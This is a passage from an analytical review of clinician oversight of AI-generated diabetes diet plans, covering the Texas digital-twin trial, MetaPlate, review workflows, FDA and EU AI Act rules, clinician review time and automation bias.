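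The forecast weight loss of 1.6 lb is well within the 5 lb limit. But losing 1.6 lb of fat overnight would take a deficit of roughly 5,600 kcal, so most of any such change would be water or ordinary variation on the scale. A reviewer shouldn't count it as a sign that the plan works.

The foods in a meal plan need to be checked separately from its nutrient targets. By typical food-table values, the trial's sample meal plan has nearly 60 g of net carbohydrate with one cup of milk and about 70 g with the optional second cup. If the plan was for someone on the ketogenic diet, it would be rated Bad, even if its nutrient targets were rated Very Good.

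### How the score returns to the optimiser

The score goes back into the objective function as a penalty multiplier, but the function has separate multipliers for glucose, weight and the keto ratio. Faruqui and colleagues don't explain how one rating becomes three multipliers. The simplest method, using the same score for all three, would have no effect.

For a hypothetical person who weighs 200 lb, plan A has a forecast glucose of 140 mg/dL and a forecast weight of 199 lb, while plan B has forecasts of 120 mg/dL and 201 lb. Under the printed formula, plan A gets a penalty of 140 for high glucose and plan B gets a penalty of 201 for weight gain, before any multiplier. Neither plan gets a penalty for its keto ratio.

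| Glucose multiplier | Weight multiplier | Cost of A | Cost of B | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 140 | 201 | A |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 140,000 | 201,000 | A |
| 1,000 | 1 | 140,000 | 201 | B |

Particle swarm optimisation moves its candidate solutions by comparing their objective values. If a Bad rating multiplies all of those values by 1,000, the comparisons don't change, so the optimiser would still rank option A higher even if a nurse rated it Bad every morning.

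A possible remedy, based on the third row, is to raise only the multiplier for the boundary that the plan missed, but this covers few of the boundaries. Glucose, weight and the keto ratio all rank as very important, so each multiplier would always be either 1 or 1,000. Okay and Good ratings come from other quantities, such as protein and steps, which have no terms in the objective function.

A nurse who gives a plan a lower rating for having too little protein therefore can't use this formula to get more protein in the next plan. Raising the protein minimum would increase it immediately.

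The trial report published in July, *Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care* (Wang, Faruqui and colleagues, 2026), gives the same formula and doesn't explain this step either. Neither paper reports how often staff gave each rating or compares the suggestions before and after a bad rating. The team also retrained the network every week, so if the suggestions improved, the ratings might not be the reason.

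### A different account of the same ratings

Wang and colleagues report that a trained nurse or interventionist reviewed every recommendation, including the foods and portion sizes, before it went out. The reviewer judged whether it was clinically appropriate, feasible and safe, then assigned a penalty from 1 (highly appropriate) to 1,000 (clinically inappropriate). Shiyu Li describes similar criteria in an interview with LSU, saying the team made sure that each recommendation was "actually doable in real life".

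That is hard to reconcile with the four-step scale, which has only four scores and no boundary for feasibility. A plan built around spareribs would score 1 if it stayed within every numerical boundary, even for someone who doesn't eat pork. A nurse using judgement might give that plan 800 because the person couldn't use it.

Staff may have started from the boundaries and then adjusted the score, but neither paper describes how. A clinic copying the method would have to decide this for itself. It would also have to define the middle of the scale with examples, because otherwise one nurse might score a suggestion 300 and another might score the same suggestion 700.

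### MetaPlate adjusts a planned meal

*MetaPlate* (Arefeen, Johnston and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) describes ratings based on judgement more fully. Its system starts with a meal a person plans to eat and looks for the smallest change that would keep glucose at or below 140 mg/dL for the next two hours.

Thirteen healthy adults (average age 26) wore a glucose monitor and a wristband for about ten days each and logged their meals. A model that predicts peak glucose after a meal was trained on data from ten of them and from 12 people in an earlier study. Its inputs include recent glucose, activity and the meal's carbohydrate, protein and fat.

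If the predicted peak is above 140, an optimiser adjusts the three nutrients to minimise this cost:

cost = (predicted peak − 140)² + λ × (sum of squared changes to the nutrients)

The first part is zero once the prediction reaches 140. The second part grows as the new meal moves away from the planned one, with nutrients scaled so that a gram of fat and a gram of carbohydrate are comparable. The weight λ sets how much keeping the meal close to the planned one counts relative to lowering the prediction.

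The search limits carbohydrate to the amount in the planned meal. It also caps protein and fat, though Arefeen and colleagues don't publish those maximums. The minimum for all three nutrients is practically zero, so these limits would allow a meal with almost no carbohydrate.

The optimiser penalises meals that miss the glucose target but does not rule them out. Only 66% of the adjusted meals had a predicted peak within the target, compared with 54% and 50% for two existing methods. The predictions are also rough. The headline error of 16.5 mg/dL is for a different model, and the one the team used had an error of 17.6. In the ten cases that Arefeen and colleagues published, the planned meals had predicted peaks of 147 to 165 mg/dL, so the error is about as large as the excess the system was meant to remove.

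An LLM then turns the adjusted nutrients into foods from a US government database. The researchers tested five LLMs on this step. Google's Gemma 4 26B came closest to the targets, with a typical error of about 0.2 g of carbohydrate, versus 4 to 11 g for the others. When the researchers put the finished meals back through the glucose model, 70% of Gemma's meals met the target, compared with 32 to 52% for the other models.

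### Why the dietitians rejected the first meals

Four registered dietitians rated the resulting meals from 1 to 10. The team rewrote the LLM's prompt in response to their comments, and six dietitians then rated a second set on the same scale.

| Average rating out of 10 | First prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual meals** | | |
| Suitable for glucose control | 7.15 | 8.04 |
| Suitable portions | 4.88 | 7.67 |
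| Fits dietary guidelines | 5.38 | 7.97 |
| Likelihood of recommending it | 3.45 | 7.10 |
| **The system as a whole** | | |
| Easy to use | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| Consistent with clinical knowledge | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| Trustworthy | 3.75 | 7.00 |
| Practical to use | 3.00 | 6.43 |
| Meal composition | 3.25 | 7.72 |

The dietitians thought the first meals were reasonable for glucose control but wouldn't have recommended them to anyone. The first prompt emphasised matching the nutrient targets exactly, and the LLM did this by adding foods to fill the gaps, such as a handful of almonds when a meal was short of fat. One dietitian objected to a plate of "meat and almonds only", and another wrote that the suggestion was a snack.

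The revised prompt prioritizes a realistic meal over the nutrient targets. The meal must have three to five foods, including a main protein source, a carbohydrate source, and a fruit or non-starchy vegetable. Portions must be normal household servings, and nuts can't be the main source of fat. The LLM should first try to get within 10% of every target. If that would make the meal unrealistic, it may relax the carbohydrate target first, then fat, then protein.

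With this prompt, the dietitians' comments changed from rejecting meals to suggesting adjustments, such as a slightly different portion or more flavour. The ratings led to a specific repair because the scores showed which quality was poor, the comments explained why, and the developers had an instruction they could change. A Texas score of 1,000 gives developers none of that detail.

Allowing carbohydrate to be adjusted first is questionable for people with diabetes, especially if they match their insulin dose to it. For a patient on a ketogenic diet, the same instruction could push a meal over a hard carbohydrate limit to make it more normal. A developer who borrowed this prompt would have to exempt the carbohydrate limit or reverse the order.

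### How far to trust the improvement

The raters and the meals both changed between rounds, so the ratings in the table aren't directly comparable. The six dietitians in the second round may have been more generous, or their ten cases may have been easier.

More generous raters don't seem to fully explain the higher scores. They would probably have raised every score, but the rating for glucose control rose by only 0.9 points, while the rating for likelihood of recommending a meal rose by 3.7. The larger gains came where the developers had changed the prompt. Still, the glucose rating started higher and had less room to rise.

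Even the number of raters is uncertain. Six people who each give a whole number from 1 to 10 can't produce an average of 6.43, but seven can. The second-round averages for individual meals also fit seven raters but not six. This discrepancy doesn't undermine the improvement, but readers can't resolve it without the individual scores.

A paired design, in which the same dietitians rate plans from both prompts for the same cases, would have avoided most of these problems. *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* reports a comparison matched by case for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that requires restricting an amino acid found in protein. Dietitians scored the plans on a 25-item checklist. Plans from a structured prompt with full clinical details averaged 3.34, and those from a brief prompt averaged 3.20. The difference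 was small but too consistent across the 24 pairs to put down to chance.

The two studies changed different things, so the smaller gain isn't evidence that MetaPlate's larger one is exaggerated. MetaPlate's first prompt had an obvious fault, and correcting such a fault can raise scores a lot. A developer who starts from a sensible prompt shouldn't expect the same gain.

Some errors also remained despite high ratings. In two of MetaPlate's ten published cases, the stated calories don't match the stated nutrients. A meal of chicken, white rice and asparagus is listed at 491 kcal, but its nutrients add up to about 337. Another, with chicken and sweet potato, is listed at 600 kcal, but its nutrients add up to 738. Some dietitians did question the protein and fat figures, according to GPT-5.5's summary of their comments.

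The first of those two meals also breaks the system's carbohydrate limit. The planned meal had 29 g of carbohydrate, and the recommendation has about 30 g according to the figures it gives. If the 150 g of rice is a cooked weight, the rice alone has about 42 g. The optimiser had a hard limit, but the LLM chose the food afterwards, and nothing enforced the limit again. Arefeen and colleagues plan to add a program that checks each finished meal against the food database.

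In another case, a woman planned a small meal with 35 g of carbohydrate, 13 g of protein and 10 g of fat, or about 280 kcal. MetaPlate suggested shrimp and asparagus with butter and olive oil, which halved the carbohydrate but raised the total to about 465 kcal, roughly 65% more than she had planned. The extra energy may be fine for a healthy 28-year-old, but a reviewer who looked only at glucose would also approve the meal for a patient trying to lose weight.

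None of the 13 people whose meals MetaPlate worked on reported a history of diabetes. The dietitians therefore had no insulin doses, kidney results or drug interactions to consider, and their ratings can't show how well MetaPlate would handle patients for whom these matter. The researchers also haven't yet tested whether people would eat the meals or whether their glucose would improve. They plan a trial with four weeks of ordinary eating followed by four weeks of using the system.

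### Which ratings could a computer do?

A computer could apply the whole four-step Texas scale, because every step compares a number with a boundary. Faruqui and colleagues suggest automating the penalties in later versions. A program would give the same figures the same rating every time, and it could recalculate the keto ratio and the energy before using them. If it accepted the printed values of 1.2 and 1,064 without recalculating them, it would repeat the mistakes.

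A fixed rule covers only what its designers thought to include. *Clinician–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration for Mediterranean Meal-Plan Generation* (Divanis, Foscolou and colleagues, 2026) shows this with MAI-DIET, a system for healthy adults. Ordinary software picks from 239 recipes and does all the arithmetic. An LLM only helped to prepare the recipe data and start the program. After building each day's menu, the software checks its energy and share of fat, and replaces a meal if either is out of range.

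All six of the four-week plans that Divanis and colleagues generated met their energy targets. Sodium also had a target, but the end-of-day check didn't include it, and the plans exceeded it by as much as 36%. Calcium was 17.5% too low in the 1,600 kcal plan. The 103 health professionals who rated the system gave it an average of 3.84 out of 5. Their rating is useful evidence that professionals might accept such plans, but it doesn't correct the excess sodium, which the researchers found by adding up the nutrients.

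In their test of diabetes menus, Karakas and colleagues rated the clarity of the advice separately from the nutritional content of the menus. One model got nearly perfect marks for clarity even though its menus were about 10% short of energy, a problem that a single overall grade would have hidden.

Clinicians' judgement is better for questions that have no numerical measure, such as whether a night-shift worker could cook the meal or whether it looks like dinner. A clinician can also treat a glucose forecast of 131 as trivial and one of 50 as an emergency, which the four-step scale can't do. But clinicians disagree, as the British diabetes specialists did when rating the accuracy of written answers.

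Researchers can measure that disagreement by having several people rate the same plans. *Benchmarking ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models for Personalized Stage-Specific Dietary Recommendations*, a study of diets for kidney disease, uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The study treats values above 0.80 as almost perfect agreement and values of 0.20 or less as slight. Neither the Texas papers nor *MetaPlate* reports such a measure, so a reader can't tell whether a second nurse or dietitian would have given similar scores.

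LLMs can also attempt some of this judgement. In *From Prediction to Intervention* (2026), an LLM judged whether another AI system's meal plans were nutritionally and logically reasonable. It accepted 98% of the plans based on data from people with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai. It accepted 83% when the researchers removed the calorie limit, and 72% when they also removed the limits on nutrient ratios.

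This doesn't necessarily contradict the experience with MetaPlate, where looser nutrient matching made the meals better. A calorie limit leaves many sensible meals to choose from, while exact targets for three nutrients in a single meal leave very few. The Shanghai figures are also one LLM's ratings of meals that nobody ate. An LLM judge might accept the same odd combinations as the LLM that wrote them, so a developer would have to compare its ratings with those of dietitians before relying on them.

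The checks from these studies divide up roughly as follows.

| Check | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Do the grams and calories add up? | A program with a food database |
| Is every nutrient within its limit? | A program, using the final foods and portions |
| Has a forecast changed implausibly since yesterday? | A program can flag it; a clinician decides what it means |
| Does the plan suit the person's drugs and illnesses? | A program for known conflicts, if its records are current; a clinician for the rest |
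| Is this a meal that someone would eat? | A dietitian, or the patient; perhaps an LLM as a first check |

A clinic that uses both kinds of rating shouldn't average them. A meal that scores 10 for portions, guidelines and realism but 2 for safety would average 8, because the good scores would outweigh the danger, just as gains elsewhere can outweigh a soft penalty. A meal that fails the safety check has to fail overall, whatever the dietitian thinks of it.

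## How can a clinician stop or change advice before the patient receives it?

A bad rating protects the patient a message was written for only if someone also withholds the message. The reviewer therefore needs a chance to stop or change it before it is sent, and enough information to see what is wrong with it. The Texas team describe in some detail how they put each message together, but not what they did with messages that failed review.

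### From the model to the phone

The Texas optimiser produced daily totals, such as 30 g of net carbohydrate, 135 g of fat and 60 g of protein. A second program used linear programming to turn these into foods and servings. The programmer sets a minimum or maximum for each nutrient's total, which is the grams in one serving of each food multiplied by the number of servings, added across all foods. The program then looks for the numbers of servings that meet every limit and score best on a chosen measure. Faruqui and colleagues aimed for variety, within each person's nutrient needs and calorie limit.

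As an illustration, suppose the program has only four foods. An ounce of pork sausage has 7 g of protein and 8 g of fat, a serving of vegetables has 5 g of net carbohydrate and 2 g of protein, a serving of blueberries has 15 g of net carbohydrate, and a teaspoon of oil has 5 g of fat. The requirements are:

- 5 × vegetables + 15 × blueberries ≤ 30 g of net carbohydrate
- 7 × sausage + 2 × vegetables ≥ 60 g of protein
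- 8 × sausage + 5 × oil ≥ 135 g of fat

Software has to check a menu again after anyone edits it, because a sensible change can break a limit that the original totals met. For example, eight ounces of sausage, three servings of vegetables, one of blueberries and 15 teaspoons of oil would meet the targets, but few people want that much oil, so a dietitian might cap it at five teaspoons. The program would then have to include 14 ounces of sausage to reach the fat target, which would raise protein to 104 g and cut the keto ratio from about 1.5 to 1.0.

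The Texas team took its foods from lists on the American Diabetes Association's website, in five groups: meat, fruit, vegetables, nuts and seeds, and saturated fats. None includes bread, rice or other grains. A low-fat plan had to have at least 195 g of carbohydrate, which would take about 13 servings of fruit unless starchy vegetables supplied much of it. The published sample plan includes milk, which is in none of the five groups, so the actual list was probably longer.

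Before the messages began, the team wrote more than 200 lines of encouragement under eight headings, including carbohydrate, fibre, self-monitoring and exercise. Staff judged what each person most needed to improve and picked a line from that heading. They had to look at each patient's records to do this, but they could choose a line about fibre without reading the meal plan beside it.

The step goal was the 70th percentile of the last ten days' counts. If someone walked 3,100, 3,800, 4,200, 4,600, 5,000, 5,200, 5,700, 6,400, 7,100 and 8,900 steps, the goal would be about 5,900, which they exceeded on three days. The goal rises and falls with how much the person walks. A drop from 6,000 to 2,500 could mean that the person is ill, even if the lower goal looks like a considerate adjustment, so a reviewer should see the trend as well as the goal. The optimiser also suggested a step count, and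 the paper doesn't explain how staff reconciled the two.

### What happened to a plan rated Bad?

Faruqui and colleagues report that the score for a suggestion went back to the model, but they don't state whether staff kept one rated Bad from reaching the patient. In Wang and colleagues' later account, staff reviewed each plan before it went out. Li described this review to LSU but didn't explain how staff stopped an unsafe plan.

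If staff replaced the Bad plans, the participants' results partly reflect those replacements, so a clinic that used the model without staff to replace Bad plans couldn't expect the same results.

The number of withheld plans would also be one of the trial's most useful safety figures. Ten people received about 900 messages in total over three months. If staff had stopped three, a clinic might consider lighter review, but if they had stopped 300, it would know the model needed close supervision.

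When a clinician stops a message, the patient still has yesterday's plan on their phone. They may assume a technical fault and repeat yesterday's meals. That does little harm if the plan was merely unappetising, but somebody has to call the patient if it was dangerous.

A clinic also has to decide what happens when nobody has reviewed a message by the time it is due. The safe default is to hold the message. Resending the last approved plan would be risky because the patient's circumstances may have changed since it was approved, so any automatic substitute should give a number to call and no diet advice.

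### Four arrangements for review

Clinics can place the reviewer at different points, and the choice determines which errors a person has a chance to prevent.

| Arrangement | What it can prevent | What the clinician needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Dangers that someone anticipated and wrote into a rule | Guidelines, and each patient's drugs, illnesses and test results |
| Approval of every message | Anticipated dangers, and unexpected ones that the reviewer notices | The finished menu, recent readings, symptoms, and a drug list with changes marked |
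| Review of flagged messages only | Dangers that trigger a flag | The same information, plus the reason for the flag |
| Audit after sending | Repeats of an error, but not its first occurrence | The messages sent, later readings, and updated drug and hospital records |

Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes has followed a ketogenic diet for two months. On Monday, a cardiologist prescribes empagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor, for her heart failure, and she takes the first tablet that evening. On Tuesday morning, the model produces another plan with 30 g of net carbohydrate. The plan shouldn't reach her, because combining the drug with this diet could lead to ketoacidosis even when her blood glucose is near normal.

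A limit set in advance works well if the patient's drug list is up to date. If the list includes an SGLT2 inhibitor, the software blocks every ketogenic plan and alerts a member of staff. The rule has to cover brand names and tablets that combine empagliflozin with another drug.

A nurse who approves every message can stop the plan if she notices the new drug. She may miss it, especially if the plan looks like the 60 she has already approved. The FDA (2026) calls this danger automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the computer didn't prompt them. Marking the drug as new since yesterday would make it easier to notice.

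When clinicians review only flagged messages, the software holds a flagged diet plan and shows a nurse the reason. Unlike a simple block, this lets the nurse arrange a different diet or call the patient's cardiologist.

An audit happens too late to change Tuesday's plan. If staff check a random one in ten messages, there is a 48% chance that they check none of the patient's first seven.

If the patient's drug list is out of date, perhaps because the cardiologist works for another health system, the advance limit doesn't block the plan. The flagging rule doesn't flag it either, so nobody reviews the message. A nurse who approves every message sees a plan that looks as safe as Monday's and will probably release it, unless she asks about new medicines or the patient has mentioned one. An auditor who uses the same list will also miss the conflict. Comparing the messages with pharmacy records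 could reveal it, but only after the patient has received the advice.

All four arrangements can therefore fail for the same reason, and a second reviewer working from the same list adds little protection. It helps more to get information from another source. The system could ask patients every week whether they have started, stopped or changed any medicine, including any for the heart or kidneys. It could also check pharmacy records, though these may miss free samples and drugs from another pharmacy.

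The software can also warn clinicians when a patient's drug list is old. FDA recommends that software for clinicians point out missing or unexpected data. A screen that shows "drugs last confirmed 94 days ago" gives a nurse a reason to call, whereas "no conflicts found" may falsely reassure her. For ketogenic diets, a clinic could withhold any plan unless someone has confirmed the list within a set number of days.

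### When to stop the plan or call the patient

Low-carbohydrate programmes run by people already have rules for stopping or changing advice before the patient receives it. *Low-Carbohydrate Nutrition Counseling With Continuous Glucose Monitoring to Improve Metabolic Health*, by Turner, Patel and colleagues, describes a 24-week programme for 38 American veterans with type 2 diabetes. All were on at least three insulin injections a day when they joined. Dietitians taught the diet, and a clinical pharmacist adjusted the drugs.

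| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Symptoms of hypoglycaemia or low blood pressure | Patient contacts the pharmacist, or seeks emergency care if the symptoms are severe |
| Fasting glucose below 100 mg/dL | Patient contacts the pharmacist |
| Blood pressure below 110/70, in someone taking drugs for it | Patient contacts the pharmacist |
| Sensor glucose below 70 mg/dL, or symptoms reported to the dietitian | Dietitian reviews how to treat hypoglycaemia and alerts the pharmacist or a doctor directly |

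The pharmacist also checked each patient's sensor data at least once a week and called or messaged anyone whose drugs needed changing.

The fasting trigger of 100 mg/dL is much stricter than the Texas lower limit of 70. A veteran with a reading of 90 was supposed to call, but the same reading falls within the Texas range of 70 to 130. For someone who injects insulin and has just cut carbohydrate, 90 can mean the next dose will be too large. The Texas trial didn't exclude people on insulin, so a plan could have been rated Very Good on a morning when the patient needed a lower dose.

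Such dose changes were routine in the veterans' programme. By the end, 26 of the 36 patients whose insulin use the team analysed had stopped short-acting insulin, and 18 had stopped long-acting insulin. A service that sends low-carbohydrate plans to people on insulin therefore needs a prescriber who can respond quickly.

Turner and colleagues also had a rule for SGLT2 inhibitors. If a patient took one only for diabetes and wanted a very-low-carbohydrate diet, the pharmacist generally stopped the drug at the first visit. If the patient needed it for heart or kidney disease, the patient generally stayed on it and ate 70 to 100 g of total carbohydrate a day. Under this rule, the woman with heart failure would probably keep taking empagliflozin and eat more carbohydrate.

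The Texas optimiser couldn't have produced that plan, because its ketogenic range stopped at 50 g of carbohydrate and its low-fat range started at 195 g. A dietitian would have had to change the ranges or write the menu by hand. The veterans' rule doesn't fully solve the problem either, because 100 g of carbohydrate on a 2,000 kcal diet is still very low by Evert and colleagues' definition.

Their protocol has no ketone trigger. Given the dangers of ketoacidosis, a clinic that offers a ketogenic diet could reasonably add these:

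- A reading of 3.0 mmol/L or more stops the plan and prompts medical assessment the same day.
- Vomiting, abdominal pain or fast breathing in someone on an SGLT2 inhibitor does the same, whatever their glucose or ketone reading.
- A new SGLT2 inhibitor, a pregnancy or a worse kidney result stops the current plan until a clinician has reviewed it.
- Several days without readings or food records prompt a call, because the patient may be too ill to send them.

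Staff should phone the patient about urgent triggers, because a text may go unread. In the empagliflozin case, the nurse would ask whether the woman feels sick and is eating and drinking normally. If she is unwell, she needs urgent care even if her glucose is normal. If she feels well, the nurse can tell her not to follow the ketogenic plan, but a prescriber has to decide about her drugs, including any insulin dose that was cut for the diet.

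### The rules in the United States

American law treats advice to clinicians differently from advice to patients. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software isn't a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a guideline.
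- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The current guidance on these conditions dates from 29 January 2026. It replaced a version issued on 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Unlike the Act, the guidance is not binding.

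Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device. However, according to FDA's *Step 7*, part of an online guide for developers, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that coaches people with diabetes on nutrition or exercise without suggesting a specific treatment. It focuses on software that analyses a patient's own data and gives specific directions for treating a disease.

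A separate policy for low-risk wellness products can cover products that claim to help someone live well with type 2 diabetes, as Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* explains.

The table applies these rules to some possible diet tools. The classifications are interpretations, and the FDA could decide differently about a particular product.

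| Tool | Likely position |
|---|---|
| An app that sends general healthy-eating tips to people with type 2 diabetes | A wellness or coaching product, with no enforcement of the device rules |
| A program that offers a dietitian several meal plans, based on diagnoses and laboratory results, and explains its reasons | Not a device, if it meets all four conditions |
| The same program using continuous glucose data | A device |
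| An alert that warns a clinician of a known conflict between a patient's drug and illness | Not a device, if it meets all four conditions |
| A program that checks sensor readings every 30 minutes and alerts a clinician to possible hypoglycaemia | A device |
| A program that texts a patient a ketogenic plan calculated from their glucose | A device, and probably a focus of FDA oversight |

A clinic's hypoglycaemia alarm could be a regulated device even if its drug-conflict alert isn't. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act urgently has too little time to review the basis for an alarm.

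The Texas system is harder to classify. The software arguably advises the nurse if she can revise or reject every plan, but it advises the patient if she only rates plans that go out anyway. Even if her approval is required, the system produced one plan a day rather than several options. The FDA makes allowances when only one option is clinically appropriate, but that is rarely true of meals. The glucose data are also a borderline case. The agency counts a single laboratory result as medical information and a continuous stream as a signal, and daily fasting readings fall somewhere between the two.

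### The rules in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. A rating button probably wouldn't meet this requirement if the message went out regardless.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to diet tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, delayed the rules for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cobalt, a law firm, lists medical devices among those products, so the 2028 date applies to diet tools.

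The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover only some diet tools. A medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it, as is usually the case for software that informs treatment decisions. The rules would probably cover a tool that plans a ketogenic diet to treat diabetes, but not a general recipe app. The medical device rules already apply.

A high-risk tool on the market before 2 August 2028 has to comply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Developers who retrain a model every week, as the Texas team did, will need to know whether retraining counts as such a change. Tools intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The European Commission can also limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection, so the duties for medical devices could still change.

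### Who is responsible?

Who must compensate an injured patient depends on negligence and product liability law, which differ from place to place. Neither the FDA guidance nor Article 14 settles the question. A clinic can still decide in advance who will do each task.

The developer has to ensure that the limits apply to the final menu and that the reviewer can see when data are missing or old. The clinic has to name a reviewer for every day messages go out, including weekends, and give that person the power to stop a message. The reviewer is responsible for deciding whether to release, change or stop a plan, and the prescriber is responsible for the drugs. Patients should know what to report, but relying on them to recognise a drug conflict is not an adequate safeguard.

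In the veterans' programme, dietitians reported low glucose to the pharmacist or a doctor, the pharmacist told the dietitians about drug changes, and the team informed each patient's primary care staff when the patient left the programme. In the Texas trial, each participant's own primary care provider was responsible for drug changes but may never have seen the daily plans.

A nurse makes a mistake if she approves a ketogenic plan when her screen shows that the patient takes empagliflozin. If she missed the drug because the screen showed a drug list from six months ago, much of the responsibility lies with the clinic that let her work from it.

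## How much clinician time does review take, and can it be cut safely?

No published study of AI diet advice for diabetes appears to report how many minutes a clinician spends on each message. Faruqui and colleagues describe how staff scored the suggestions and chose the lines of encouragement, but not how long this took. The abstract of *Human-in-the-Loop AI Digital Twin to Extend Virtual Precision Diabetes Care Between Visits* calls the Texas system "potentially scalable" but doesn't report staff time either. Only ten people received the daily messages, so spending ten minutes on each would have taken less than two hours a day, but a clinic with hundreds of patients couldn't spend that long on each message.

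### What review would cost a clinic

Suppose a clinic has 500 patients, each gets one message a day, and a nurse takes one minute to review each message. Review would take 8 hours and 20 minutes a day, or about 58 hours over a seven-day week. That is about one and a half full-time jobs at 40 hours each, before allowing for breaks, holidays or phone calls. Each patient's messages would take about six hours to review a year, three times the hours of nutrition therapy that Medicare usually covers after the first year.

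If software flags 10% of the messages and the nurse reads only those, the daily total falls to 50 minutes. But flagged messages are likely to be the hard ones. If the nurse has to open the patient's record and make a call, each message could take ten minutes, and 50 of them would again take 500 minutes.

| Assumed time per message | All 500 messages | 50 flagged messages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2 h 47 min | 17 min |
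| 1 minute | 8 h 20 min | 50 min |
| 3 minutes | 25 h | 2 h 30 min |
| 10 minutes | 83 h 20 min | 8 h 20 min |

### Measured times for AI-drafted replies

Among tasks with measured times, answering patients' messages is the closest to reviewing AI-generated diet advice. Some hospitals now use an LLM to draft replies, and a clinician edits or discards each draft before replying.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. For each of 919 replies, the clinician could start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page, and the hospital's computer logs recorded the time spent. The researchers counted a draft as kept if at least about 10% of its wording matched the final reply.

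| Median time | Blank page | Draft mostly discarded | Draft kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting the reply | 34 s | 54 s | 53 s |
| Writing or editing | 88 s | 100 s | 74 s |
| Total | 157 s | 171 s | 153 s |

(The parts don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

Clinicians who kept a draft spent 14 seconds less on writing but 19 seconds more before they started writing. Total time differed by four seconds, which could easily be chance. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, but only about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful part of one. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for easier messages.

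An American study with a comparison group, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024), found much the same in 10,679 replies. Median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds among the 25 physicians who got drafts first, but barely changed among 70 physicians without them. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, the drafts led to longer replies and did not affect the time physicians took to write them.

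Drafts can also create unnecessary reading. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of their drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, which appears to describe the same study, puts the saving at about 20 seconds a reply. Time spent reviewing and editing drafts might cancel that out.

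*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found across 35 studies that clinicians often feel drafts help even when measurements show no time saved. Tim Burdick, a family doctor quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), guesses that a draft would help substantially only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. His team analysed 146,000 conversations but has not yet measured how long editing takes.

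Diet review would probably take more clinician time than these studies suggest. In the studies, somebody had to answer many of the patients' questions anyway, so a draft could replace some writing. Few dietitians write each patient a new menu every morning, so all the time spent checking AI menus is extra work. Reading a short text may take under a minute, but the reviewer also has to check portions, recent readings and the drug list.

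Checking for medical errors takes longer. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft consultation notes, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. Editing notes is a different task, but at that rate, checking 500 messages a day would take 37.5 hours. The same review credits human checking with reducing clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so checking improves safety but doesn't remove every error.

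Omissions may be the hardest errors to find, because nothing on the page looks wrong. In one of the Dartmouth conversations, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. If a woman on a ketogenic diet had the same complaint, a reviewer who only corrected the draft's wording could miss a pregnancy, which would be a reason to stop the diet.

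### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for automation bias, or over-reliance on a computer's suggestions. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and used the standard scale to rate how suspicious each one looked. A supposed AI product suggested a rating first. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

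When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced followed wrong suggestions often enough to get most of those cases wrong.

The percentages show that a specialist can let an error pass despite having the knowledge to catch it. They don't predict how many bad meal plans a nurse would approve, because the researchers invented the AI product and its mistakes, and a real clinic would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

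Training doesn't fully protect clinicians from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, even though consulting the advice was optional. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

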